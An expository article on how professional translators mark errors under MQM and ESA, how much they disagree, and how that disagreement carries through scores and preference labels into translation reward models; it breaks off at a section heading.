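# What low agreement among professional translators implies for expert preference data

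## How translation errors are marked, scored and turned into preferences

AI developers pay people to judge their systems' outputs. They use some of these judgements to find out which of several systems does best, and others to train a model to recognise what a good output looks like. For skilled work such as translation, law and design, they often hire professionals, hoping that experts will recognise good work where other people would not. Expert preference data record which of two outputs an expert thought better.

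Translation offers an unusually good check on that hope. For more than a decade, researchers have given several professionals the same translation and the same written instructions, then measured how closely their judgements agree. They call this inter-rater agreement, where a rater is anyone who judges an output. Much of this work uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which raters mark each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. MQM came out of two European Union research projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. Translation companies use it to check the work they buy and sell, and WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has used it since 2021 to compare systems.

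Many researchers follow the version of MQM that Freitag, Foster and colleagues developed at Google in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). For that study, professional translators marked errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations by ten "systems", a few of which were human translators. WMT had until then relied on researchers and crowd workers, whose ranking of the Chinese-to-English systems correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking. Professional raters in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) used an adapted version of the 2021 guidelines.

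### One judgement under MQM

The rater, a native speaker of the target language, sees the whole document, with the source text and translation side by side. The rater judges the translation in segments of one or more sentences, reads them in their natural order, and may go back to revise earlier judgements. In doubtful cases, the rater decides whether a phrase is an error by how well it works in this document, even if it would look odd alone or pass elsewhere.

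When raters find an error, they highlight the text that contains it, called the error span. Under the instructions, each span should be the smallest sensible unit, so two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors. If the translation omits words, raters highlight the missing words in the source instead.

The rater then assigns the error a category. The main categories are accuracy (the translation adds, drops, distorts or fails to translate something), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation, register), terminology, style, and locale convention (the format of things such as dates, names and currencies). If one stretch of text contains several errors, the rater records only the most severe. If they are equally severe, the rater records the one whose category comes first in the list.

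Finally, raters assign each error a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error loses no meaning, but the reader would notice it and find the text less clear or less pleasant. A third level, neutral, lets raters log a personal preference that they do not count as an error. Many versions of MQM also have a critical level above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected the line between critical and major to be highly subjective, and thought raters would find it easier to separate true errors from imperfections.

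Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, marking only the five worst if there are more. When a translation is too garbled to pick out separate errors, they give the whole segment a single mark, called non-translation.

These rules leave a good deal open. For example, they don't settle whether "1 inch" should become "1 Zoll" in German (*Zoll* is the German word for inch) or 2.54 centimetres. Freitag and colleagues raised this case but decided against writing a long list of rulings, because they had hired professional raters largely for their judgement. The instructions therefore fit on one page, and two raters can disagree about whether something is an error, where it begins and ends, what kind it is, and how much it matters.

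### From marks to a score

A simple table of penalties turns the marks into a number.

| Severity | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error points, from 0 if the rater found no error to 25 at worst. Freitag and colleagues settled on 5 points for a major error after trying values from 1 to 10. Minor punctuation errors add almost nothing to the score because software can easily correct them. But a missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", is a major error and adds 5 points.

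Three raters scored each segment in the 2021 study, and the segment's final score is the average of their scores. The average can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose a translation contains one questionable phrase, which the first rater marks as a major error, the second marks as a minor error, and the third leaves unmarked. Their scores are 5, 1 and 0, so the average is 2. A translation in which all three raters found the same two minor errors also scores 2.

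The score depends mostly on severity. The length of a span has no effect, and the category has hardly any, outside punctuation and non-translation. But moving one error from minor to major adds four points. In the English–German data, the best human translator averaged 0.75 points per segment and the worst machine system 2.99, so one rater changing the severity of one error adds more points than the gap between them. Many such changes may barely move an average over the 1,418 segments in that test, but one can decide a comparison between two translations of a single sentence.

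MQM's designers are wary of scoring single sentences. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) argue that error counts become a usable measure of quality at around 300 words, and they cite an earlier calculation that a stable score takes more than 200 sentences. One of their reasons is that a translation company checks a few pages to estimate the quality of a long document, and a few sentences are too small a sample for that. This reason doesn't apply when the sentence itself is being judged, and they allow an exception when the sample covers the entire text. Their other reason, that linguists read a single sentence differently, still applies in full.

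WMT has since moved much of its human evaluation to a lighter method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters still mark error spans as minor or major, but they don't categorize them, and they score the translation from 0 to 100 themselves, whereas MQM calculates the score with a fixed formula. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the two de facto gold standards at WMT. For its 2026 campaign, WMT chose a contrastive form of ESA, which shows raters several translations of the same document at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues designed it in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 error spans in the data from that campaign, 49.1% of them major and none with a category. The newer data can therefore show whether raters agree on where errors occur and how severe they are, but not on what kind of errors they are.

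Fixed formulas also differ. WMT (2026) converts error marks from automatic evaluators into scores. These evaluators, which translation researchers call metrics, are programs or language models that score translations or mark their errors. The conversion starts from 100 and subtracts 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, a ratio of four to one. Freitag and colleagues used five to one. Under their 2021 weights, a translation with one major error ties with a translation that has five minor errors, at 5 penalty points each. Under the WMT conversion, the same error marks give scores of 90 and 87.5, so the translation with one major error is preferred.

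### From scores to preferences

A preference label records that a rater judged one output better than another. The direct way to get one is to show a rater both outputs and ask which is better. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) does this with a five-point scale that runs from "much better" for one output, through "about the same", to "much better" for the other. The indirect way is to score each output separately and compare the scores. Under MQM, the translation with fewer penalty points wins, and equal points make a tie.

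Preference labels are the raw material for a reward model, a model that learns from them to give any output a single score. Developers then use the score to select the best of several outputs, or to train another model to produce outputs that score well. Laboratories train chatbots towards helpfulness and safety in this way. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

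$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The more evenly raters are split, the smaller the gap the formula produces between the two translations' scores. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting scores are about 0.85 apart. If the raters split evenly, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be for two translations of identical quality. An even split can also mean that the translations are good in different ways and that raters care about different things, but the scores can't distinguish these cases.

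In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) applied the method to translation. They took human ratings from past WMT campaigns, some of them MQM scores, paired up translations of the same source, and trained a reward model to score the higher-rated one above the other. They used pairs instead of the ratings themselves because human ratings are noisy, and a model trained to predict exact ratings learns some of the noise. Their version built on the same language model as COMET-22, an evaluator trained to predict the ratings, beat it by 2.6 percentage points at ranking whole systems and by 0.9 at ranking translations of single segments.

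Tan and Monz also changed the standard training method in two ways. They penalised scores outside the range from −3 to 3, because without the penalty training pushed the scores up indefinitely. They also added a margin, so that the further apart the human ratings of two translations were, the more the model had to score the better one above the other. With such a margin, a dispute over an error's severity matters even when it doesn't change which translation wins, because it changes how strongly the model learns the preference. They then used the reward model to train a translation system, which improved as a result. A translator's decision to mark an error as major can therefore affect the behaviour of a finished system through a series of automatic steps.

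Marking errors and turning them into scores and preferences cannot settle what a good translation is. Freitag and colleagues ask how to weigh a translation that sounds somewhat more natural than another but contains a slight inaccuracy. Counting one kind of fault as five points and the other as one is one answer, but different weights would give different answers. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating what counts as a good output precisely enough to train a model towards it.

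In commercial translation, the client decides much of how errors are marked and scored. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a tutorial on MQM, tells project managers to start from the specifications negotiated between the client and the translation provider, and to choose error types and weights to suit. It gives default penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and severe errors, but says that no metric is universal, because an error may be critical in one project and minor in another. A news article in a research test set has no client, so the raters must imagine who will read it and what that reader needs, and they may imagine different readers.

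Preference labels make it harder to see why raters disagree. MQM annotations can show that one rater objected to a mistranslation and another to a stiff phrase. A preference label records only which translation the rater chose, so when two labels conflict, a developer cannot tell whether a rater was careless or had a different idea of good translation.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement can be measured as the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, but raters would agree on some items even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 segments and mark whether each one contains an error.

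| | Rater B: error | Rater B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: error | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater A: no error | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 segments, so raw agreement is 0.70. Each rater reports an error in 55% of segments. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "error" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of cases and both would say "no error" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, which makes 0.505 in all. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters cover:

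$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.39$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, repeats the common rule that values above 0.6 are acceptable. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, points out that such thresholds have never been generally accepted.

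Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the raters still disagree on 30 segments, but both find an error in 65 and neither finds one in 5, raw agreement is still 0.70. Each rater now marks an error in 80% of the segments, which raises chance agreement to 0.68 and lowers kappa to 0.06. Two raters can therefore get very different kappas on a weak translation system and a middling one, even if they behave much the same on both.

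Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings, and can treat minor against major as a smaller disagreement than no error against major. With two raters and unordered categories, it is nearly the same as kappa. James calls the two equivalent in that case, but according to the manual of GATE, a software toolkit for annotating text, alpha differs slightly from a close relative of kappa. On the 100 segments in the table, alpha is 0.397 and kappa is 0.394.

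Both measures need a fixed list of items, but a rater marking errors may highlight any stretch of text, so nobody can count the spans that two raters agreed to leave unmarked. Researchers therefore often use span F1, which treats one rater's marks as predictions of the other's. If the first rater marks four spans, the second marks two, and they have one in common, then a quarter of the first rater's spans match and half of the second's do. F1 combines these two shares into one score, here 0.33.

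The score depends heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose one rater highlights "new crown" and another highlights "new crown epidemic", a word-for-word rendering of a Chinese name for Covid-19. They have plainly seen the same error, but they score 0 if only exact matches count. WMT gives partial credit for shared characters. All nine characters of the shorter span lie inside the longer one, which has eighteen, so F1 is 0.67. Span F1 doesn't correct for chance, and with partial credit, raters who mark a lot of text will overlap to some extent by accident.

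Pairwise ranking agreement is based on verdicts rather than individual errors. It is the share of translation pairs on which two sources (raters, methods or automatic evaluators) give the same verdict of better, worse or equal. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) proposed it in *Ties Matter* after noticing that the usual correlation measures gave no credit for recognising a tie. In their example, human raters give six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 points, which makes fifteen pairs. An evaluator that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 gets one pair wrong and reaches 0.93. An evaluator that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 orders the last two correctly but misses all six ties, and reaches 0.60. The second evaluator scored higher on several of the older measures.

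The score an evaluator can get without judging the translations depends on how many pairs tie. In the 2022 WMT data for English to German, 53% of pairs tie on MQM score, mostly because neither translation has any errors. An evaluator that always answered "equal" would score 0.53, while one that chose randomly between "better" and "worse" would score about 0.24. On data without ties, their scores would be 0 and 0.50.

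For these reasons, a figure on one measure is a poor guide to a figure on another. A kappa of 0.5 means that two raters' agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. A span F1 of 0.5 means that roughly half of their marks have a counterpart, which may be respectable or poor depending on the matching rule and on how much they marked. A pairwise ranking agreement of 0.5 may be no better than chance. Even two alphas can be incomparable if one measures agreement on error marks and the other, like the alpha that Song and colleagues report, measures agreement on verdicts of better, worse or equal. None of the four measures shows whether the raters are right. As James notes, raters can agree closely because their guidelines are crude, and they can disagree because the text is ambiguous.

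### How one severity changes the preference

The phrase "new crown epidemic" comes from an example in Song and colleagues, which compares two English translations of a Chinese news report on the recovery of tourism in Singapore. In the first translation, the rater marks "new crown" as a major mistranslation and "Return to" as a minor grammatical error, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6 points. In the second, the rater marks three minor errors: "full-year" and "up" as unnatural style, and "pre-coronavirus" as a mistranslation. The second translation wins because it has only 3 points.

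A second rater might find the same five errors but mark "new crown" as minor. That would be reasonable, because the sentence goes on to mention an epidemic and the year 2019, and many readers would work out what the phrase means. Marking it major is also defensible, because other readers would not, and a major error is one that *may* confuse the reader. With the second rater's marks, the first translation scores 1 + 1 = 2 points and the other still scores 3, so the preference reverses.

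Other disagreements would not have changed which translation won. If the second rater had classified "new crown" as a terminology error, or highlighted the whole phrase, the first translation would still have had 6 points. If the second rater had overlooked "pre-coronavirus", the score would have been 6 against 2.

Adding raters does not necessarily settle which translation is better. If a third rater also calls "new crown" a minor error, two of the three prefer the first translation. But its average score is (6 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.33, against 3 for the second, so a preference label based on the averages favors the second.

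The first two raters would score high on most measures of agreement. They marked the same five spans, so their span F1 is 1. They chose the same category every time and the same severity four times out of five, but their pairwise ranking agreement on this pair is 0.

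## How much translators disagree when they mark the same text

The two raters who disagreed about "new crown" had marked the same five errors and highlighted the same words. Professional translators rarely agree that closely. Published agreement figures usually combine disagreements about whether there is an error, where it is, what kind it is and how serious it is, even though some of these affect a translation's score far more than others.

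### Whether there is an error

*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) reports an early study of MQM in which professional translators from commercial translation companies marked errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs (English–Spanish and English–German, in both directions). Three to five translators worked on each pair. They were given written guidelines, a webinar and a list of about twenty error types, and could ask the researchers questions. The researchers had picked "near misses", sentences that needed only one to three edits, so that errors would seldom overlap. That should have made the task easier than marking a garbled text.

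The translators found very different numbers of errors. For Spanish to English, the four raters marked 98, 157, 229 and 255. For English to German, the five raters marked between 216 and 315. Such differences limit how closely raters can agree. Even if every one of the 98 errors one rater marked matched one of the 255 another marked, their span F1 would be only 0.56. Raters also disagreed about whether a sentence had any errors at all in 8% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the language pair.

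More recent data look much the same. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, Apple) analysed WMT's 2023 MQM data for English–German and Chinese–English, in which professional raters had marked each translation in three independent rounds. Two marks counted as a match if they shared a single character, whatever their category and severity. Even with this generous rule, F1 averaged 0.51, so roughly half of the errors one rater marked had no counterpart among another's.

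Apple collected its own MQM data on translations of web pages in 70 language pairs. An outside company recruited and trained the raters, and two of them marked each translation. F1 was lower here, at 0.36. These data are weaker evidence about professional translators, because the outside company hired linguists for rare language pairs when it could not find professional raters. The table gives the average F1 between two human raters in each data set.

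| What the two raters have to agree on | WMT 2023, two language pairs | Web pages, 70 language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping spans | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Highlighted characters | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Overlapping spans, both major | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Overlapping spans, both minor | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Overlapping spans, both mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Overlapping spans, both omission | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Overlapping spans, both awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
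| Overlapping spans, both grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Overlapping spans, both spelling | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Raters seldom agreed that a translation was free of errors. If two raters each mark 10 out of 100 segments as error-free, an F1 of 0.10 would mean that they had only one of those segments in common, which is no better than picking at random. The segments in both data sets are long, averaging about 140 words, and Almaghout and colleagues suspect that in a nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs, raters often disagree about whether a small flaw counts as an error. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the F1 was 0.47 in WMT's 2025 data, where most segments are also long but raters used the lighter ESA method.

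The low agreement on spelling is hard to attribute to taste, because spelling has rules. More likely, one rater noticed the error and the other missed it or put it in a different category. Raters often miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional raters who checked their own earlier marks added 30% to 41% more errors.

### Where the error is

Two raters can notice the same error and still mark it differently. One Spanish translation in the 2014 study says that a student "had been" (*había sido*) to Eton, where Spanish needs *había ido*, "had gone". One rater highlighted only *sido*, the word that has to change, while another highlighted the whole verb. Raters also agreed that the words *primer año estudiante de PPE* ("first-year PPE student") in the same sentence were in the wrong order, but only some of them included *de PPE* in the span. Spanish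 allows two correct orders here, and only one requires moving *de PPE*, so the right span depends on which correction the rater has in mind.

Lommel and colleagues calculated kappa word by word. Two raters agree on a word if they assign it the same error type or if both leave it unmarked. In the sentence about Eton, raters 2 and 3 found the same two types of error, but their kappa is only 0.53 because they highlighted different words. Rater 1 found a third error that both of them missed, yet raters 1 and 3 have a kappa of 0.89 because they highlighted the same words for the other two errors. If the researchers had compared only the types of error, raters 2 and 3 would have agreed perfectly.

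Over the whole study, kappa between two raters ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30. WMT's raters, who at that time only graded translations, agreed slightly more, averaging between 0.32 and 0.40 for the same language pairs. The 0.30 combines disagreements about whether there is an error, where it is and what type it is, so we can't tell from it which of these lowered agreement most.

The researchers also counted disagreements separately for each error type. For German to English, raters disagreed about whether a sentence had a word-order error in 8.9% of comparisons, and about where the error was in 24.2%. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers could not always distinguish one error with two spans from two separate errors. Still, it makes sense that raters would disagree about the location of word-order errors, since they could highlight the misplaced word,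 the place where it belongs or everything in between.

*LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between noticing an error and marking its boundaries. Six raters, two of them senior linguists, marked translations between English and several Arabic dialects, using error categories that the researchers had developed from MQM. On 377 translations with marks from two raters, F1 was 0.82 if any overlap counted as a match and 0.44 if the spans had to be identical. Both figures may overstate agreement, because the raters settled about 40% of the data in joint sessions where they talked until they agreed, so the difference between the figures is more informative than their level.

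Disagreements over where an error starts and ends don't change an MQM score, but they matter to a developer who wants to train a model to locate errors. They also lower any agreement figure that counts words or characters, so a low figure of that kind can make raters' scores look less consistent than they are.

### What kind of error it is

Mistranslation caused the most disagreement in the 2014 study. In 23% to 27% of comparisons, one rater found a mistranslation in a sentence and another did not. The range was 13% to 25% for terminology, and for function words (small grammatical words such as prepositions and articles) it was 8% for English to German to 30% for Spanish to English. These figures partly reflect how common each type of error is, since raters can't often disagree about something that hardly ever occurs. But Lommel and colleagues found that raters also confused mistranslation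 with terminology. They tended to call a wrong phrase a mistranslation and a wrong single word a terminology error, although length doesn't distinguish the two categories.

Some errors fit several categories equally well. The third error in the sentence about Eton, which only one rater marked, is in a quotation where the student insults somebody. The English begins with "You're", and the Spanish translation begins with *Es*, which normally means "is". A Spanish speaker whom the researchers consulted confirmed that this is wrong, but it could be wrong in three ways:

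- The translator should have written *Eres*, the informal "you are". *Es* has the wrong meaning, so this is a mistranslation.
- The translator should have written *Usted es*, the formal "you are". *Usted* is missing, so this is an omission.
- Spanish often drops the pronoun, so the sentence has an unspoken *tú* (informal "you") as its subject. *Es* doesn't match that subject, so this is an agreement error.

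Each category calls for a different correction, and nothing in the English shows whether the student is being formal. Under the guidelines, raters in such cases were supposed to choose the first category on the list that fit, unless a more specific one also applied. By that rule the error is a mistranslation, but the rater who marked *Es* called it an agreement error. As Lommel and colleagues point out, the rule works only if the rater thinks of the first category. A rater who finds the phrase awkward but doesn't think its meaning is wrong might never consider mistranslation.

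The researchers had also overestimated how well their raters could name grammatical errors. Translators know how to correct a sentence, but their work doesn't usually require them to classify its errors. Some raters asked how to label an error that seemed to fit a broad category but none of its subcategories. For instance, the verb in "he slept the baby" can't take an object, and the list had no entry for that error, so raters should have labelled it "grammar". Some raters may have used such broad labels whenever they felt unsure, while more confident colleagues chose specific ones.

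Raters agree more easily on broad error categories, but those categories give a developer less information. When Magdy and colleagues had raters apply ordinary MQM categories to the Arabic translations, raters labelled 60% of all errors as mistranslation, using it as a catch-all for misread proverbs, wrong dialects and many other problems. The researchers' own scheme has six broad levels, each divided into detailed types. Where two raters' spans overlapped, F1 was 0.66 for the broad level and 0.48 for the detailed type.

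Whether raters call *Es* a mistranslation, an omission or an agreement error has little effect on the score. It matters more that two of the three raters left it unmarked. Developers can therefore tolerate a lot of disagreement about categories if they only want scores or preference labels, but not if they want to know what to fix in a system.

### How serious it is

Early research covers severity the least, even though severity affects the score the most. Lommel and colleagues listed differing views of severity as one cause of disagreement but did not measure those differences.

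Magdy and colleagues measured agreement on category and severity where two raters had marked overlapping spans. Kappa was 0.68 for the broad category but only 0.43 for severity (minor, major or critical). So even raters who had noticed the same problem and mostly agreed on its nature often disagreed about how serious it was. When the researchers required the span, detailed type and severity all to match, F1 fell to 0.39.

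The Apple figures for severity are harder to interpret, because an error that one rater missed lowers them as much as an error that both raters saw but graded differently. In the WMT data, raters agreed more on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33), but on the 70 language pairs they agreed less on major errors (0.20) than on minor ones (0.27). Almaghout and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

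Some raters are also harsher than others overall. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, six professionals marked translations in each language pair. Each rater judged all ten systems' translations of their assigned documents, and all had about the same amount of work, so their average penalties should have been similar. For English–German, the averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment (0.85 to 1.23 times the mean). For Chinese–English, they ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 (0.71 to 1.26 times the mean). Raters did not all see the same documents, so harder texts may explain part of the spread. A rater's average can be high because they marked more errors or because they called more of them major.

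Raters with nearly the same average could penalize different kinds of errors. In English–German, rater 2 averaged 1.79 points and rater 6 averaged 1.76, but accuracy errors accounted for 0.82 of rater 2's points and 1.21 of rater 6's. Rater 2 made up the difference mainly by marking awkward style, a category that rater 6 hardly used. Although the two are about equally strict overall, they might well disagree if they had to choose between a stiff but faithful translation and a natural one with a slip in meaning.

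A rater's harshness has little effect on a comparison when the same person scores every translation. Each rater in the 2021 study marked all ten versions of a document, so a strict rater penalised every system alike. Harshness can distort the comparison when different people score the translations. In Chinese–English, the average penalties of the best and worst machine systems differed by 0.82 points, while those of the mildest and harshest raters differed by 2.77. If a developer turned such scores into preference labels without checking who had given them, many labels would reflect which translation had gone to the milder rater.

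### How much the scores differ

Two raters can each mark an error that the other misses and still arrive at the same total. If their disagreements cancel out in this way, they matter less to a developer who needs only a score.

Freitag and colleagues measured how often two raters gave a segment roughly the same score. They sorted scores into seven bins: exactly 0, above 0 and up to 5, above 5 and up to 10, and so on, with a separate bin for the maximum of 25. Agreement averaged 0.584 for English–German, with pairs of raters ranging from 0.536 to 0.663. For Chinese–English, it averaged 0.412, with pairs ranging from 0.356 to 0.488.

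A segment with one minor error, which scores 1, falls into the same bin as a segment with one major error, which scores 5. Two raters could therefore disagree about the severity of the only error in a sentence and still count as agreeing. Freitag and colleagues don't say whether they corrected the figures for chance agreement, so it is unclear how 0.584 compares with a kappa.

A separate group of professionals graded the same segments from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and they agreed much less, at 0.304 for English–German and 0.169 for Chinese–English. Having to mark errors seems to make scores more consistent between raters, although part of the gap may come from the wide bins, where two low scores can easily match.

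Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, recalculated agreement on the English–German annotations from the 2021 study and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.208 at the segment level and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.456 at the span level. These two figures and the one above describe the same raters, so quoting only one can make their agreement look acceptable or very poor.

Yan and colleagues also collected MQM annotations, covering six translation directions and three subject areas. Before starting on the rest, the two expert raters for each task completed two rounds in which they marked ten groups of translations and then discussed their disagreements, with feedback from the researchers. Kappa averaged about 0.35 over the eight tasks, ranging from 0.234 (Hindi to Chinese) to 0.544 (English to Chinese).

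Almaghout and colleagues calculated alpha directly on MQM scores, so small differences between scores counted less than large ones. They compared the results with 0.667, a widely used minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Both language pairs in the WMT data were well below that. Only a few of the 70 language pairs in Apple's data reached it, including Russian to English and Chinese to English (from both simplified and traditional characters). Chinese to English reached the minimum in Apple's data but not in the WMT data, which had different texts and raters, so the languages alone can't explain how well raters agree.

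Agreement was lowest between pairs of languages that did not include English. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha was close to zero or negative, which means one rater's score did not predict the other's. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one of the two rounds of marking went wrong for these pairs. An alpha near zero is probably better evidence of a failed annotation project than of how much competent translators disagree.

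The researchers also write that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for a task as difficult and subjective as marking translation errors, and that nobody has established a better one. In 2014, Lommel and colleagues cited an even stricter minimum of 0.85. Such thresholds also don't account for how the scores are used. A low alpha does less harm to an average over a thousand segments than to a preference label for a single segment.

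Experts also disagree when asked directly which translation they prefer. In a preliminary test, Yan and colleagues showed six expert raters 40 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, one by a professional translator and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Any two raters preferred the same translation between 50% and 82.5% of the time, with an average of 62% across all fifteen pairs of raters. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the average was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Forty pairs from two documents is a small sample, and the translations may have been close in quality, but the raters were making exactly the kind of judgement that goes into a preference label.

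### A study with higher agreement

For *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018), two raters marked errors in three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English sentences. Their kappa was 0.51, well above the average of 0.30 in the 2014 study. On the simpler question of whether a translation contained any error, kappa was 0.64.

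Much of the improvement comes from how the researchers counted. They checked whether both raters had found the same type of error somewhere in the sentence, and ignored where the raters had marked it. In the sentence about Eton, for example, raters 2 and 3 have a kappa of 0.53 word by word, but agree perfectly on the types of error. Klubička and colleagues advise readers to treat the comparison with the earlier study with caution.

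The raters also had more in common. Both were native speakers of Croatian with master's degrees in English linguistics and information science, and both had used MQM before. They could see a professional translation of each sentence, which may have drawn them towards the same idea of a correct answer. They occasionally discussed difficult sentences together, so their judgements were not fully independent. Any of these conditions could raise agreement without making the raters better judges of translation.

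Even under these conditions, one rater counted 771 errors and the other 595. But both found the most errors in the oldest type of system and the fewest in the neural one, so they would have ranked the three systems in the same order.

Agreement fell as the systems improved. On types of error, kappa was 0.56 for the weakest system, 0.49 for the middle one and 0.44 for the neural system. On whether a sentence contained any error, it fell from 0.80 to 0.67 and then to 0.51. Klubička and colleagues think that a good system's errors are more debatable. Anyone would call a garbled sentence wrong, but translators can disagree about whether a slightly odd word in a fluent sentence is an error. The effect of error frequency on kappa probably doesn't explain the drop. The weakest system made about three errors per sentence, so few of its sentences can have been error-free. That kind of imbalance usually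 lowers kappa, but this system had the highest.

The comparison used two raters and 100 sentences, and the systems are long out of date. But an extreme case in the Apple study fits the same explanation. Alpha exceeded 0.90 for English to Egyptian Arabic, where most of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. If agreement does fall as translations improve, figures from older systems will overstate how well experts agree on the outputs developers now want to compare.

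### Why raters differ

When a rater leaves a phrase unmarked, the annotation does not show whether the rater missed the problem or saw it and let it pass. The two translators who did not mark *Es* may have read too quickly, or they may have taken it for a formal "you are" with the pronoun left out and found that tolerable. Lommel and colleagues treat *Es* as an error that two raters missed, and their Spanish speaker supports them, but they do not report what the two raters thought.

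The cause of the disagreement is similarly uncertain for almost every figure above. Lommel and colleagues expected dialect, education and personal opinion to substantially influence what translators mark, but thought this influence would be hard to measure without questioning the raters at length. Twelve years later, Almaghout and colleagues still call for research into the causes of low agreement, and mention fatigue on long documents as one possibility.

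In *Agree to Disagree*, Popović (2021) studied errors that students and researchers had highlighted, but not categorized, in Croatian and Serbian translations of English user reviews. She looked for a probable linguistic cause of each error, then calculated how much two raters' highlighting overlapped, using the same formula as F1. When raters were looking for changes in meaning, the overlap was 84% for mistranslated words but only 35% for omissions.

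She found no linguistic cause for about a quarter of the highlighted words, and the overlap on those words was only 20%. She attributes these marks partly to personal taste in style and partly to raters who highlighted a whole stretch of text around a small error.

Popović concludes that clearer instructions could easily remove some disagreements, such as those over omissions and verb forms. Others seem to her inherent in the task. When a translation gets a negation wrong, for example, the error may affect the whole sentence, and raters can reasonably highlight different parts of it. Her findings are limited evidence about professionals because her raters were not professional translators. She also inferred the causes of disagreement from the raters' marks without asking them.

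Raters don't always agree with themselves either. Lommel and colleagues cite WMT results from 2013 in which raters judged the same translations more than once, and kappa between a rater's own judgements never exceeded 0.65. Two raters with identical standards would therefore still disagree fairly often, because neither applies those standards the same way every time. If each rater marks a text only once, researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency and how much from a lasting difference over what makes a translation good.

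## Experiments that change how translators are asked to judge

Researchers can begin to separate oversights, unclear instructions and real differences in standards by changing how raters work. They have asked raters to judge the same text twice, check existing marks and compare translations side by side. They have also given raters clearer instructions and more time, and hired better-qualified people. If a change raises agreement, whatever it corrected was probably one cause of the low agreement.

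### Judging the same text twice

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced ESA in *Error Span Annotation* and had raters judge the same English–German translations twice, two months apart. Some raters used ESA, while professionals who already knew MQM used MQM. Only 29.3% of the MQM marks overlapped by even one character between a rater's two rounds, and only 16.9% also kept the same severity. Raters were more consistent about which segments had problems, flagging the same segment again for major errors about 82% of the time.

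These raters were not very thorough, however. They marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's professional raters had marked 3.37 in the same translations. As an attention check, the researchers replaced a few words in some translations with random ones, for example changing "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". The MQM raters marked only 76% of these planted errors. Raters who miss obvious nonsense about a quarter of the time will often contradict their own earlier marks without having changed their minds, so 29.3% probably understates how consistent a careful professional would be.

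The ESA raters' overall scores were also unstable. The correlation between a rater's scores in the two rounds was 0.40, compared with 0.48 between two separate groups of raters. A rater's earlier scores therefore predicted their later ones no better than a different group's scores would have.

Zouhar and colleagues found much more consistency. They had professional translators score English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100 and included some translations twice. When raters saw one translation at a time, their two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points on average, while two different raters' scores differed by 20.0. The repeats appeared among the other translations of the same document, so raters may have remembered their first score.

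The two studies also measured different things. If one rater always gives 20 points less than another, their scores differ by 20 points but correlate perfectly. Both results would make sense if some raters are consistently harsher than others, while raters' views of which translation is better vary about as much from month to month as from person to person. When the same rater judges both translations, only the variation in those views affects the preference label.

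### Checking marks that already exist

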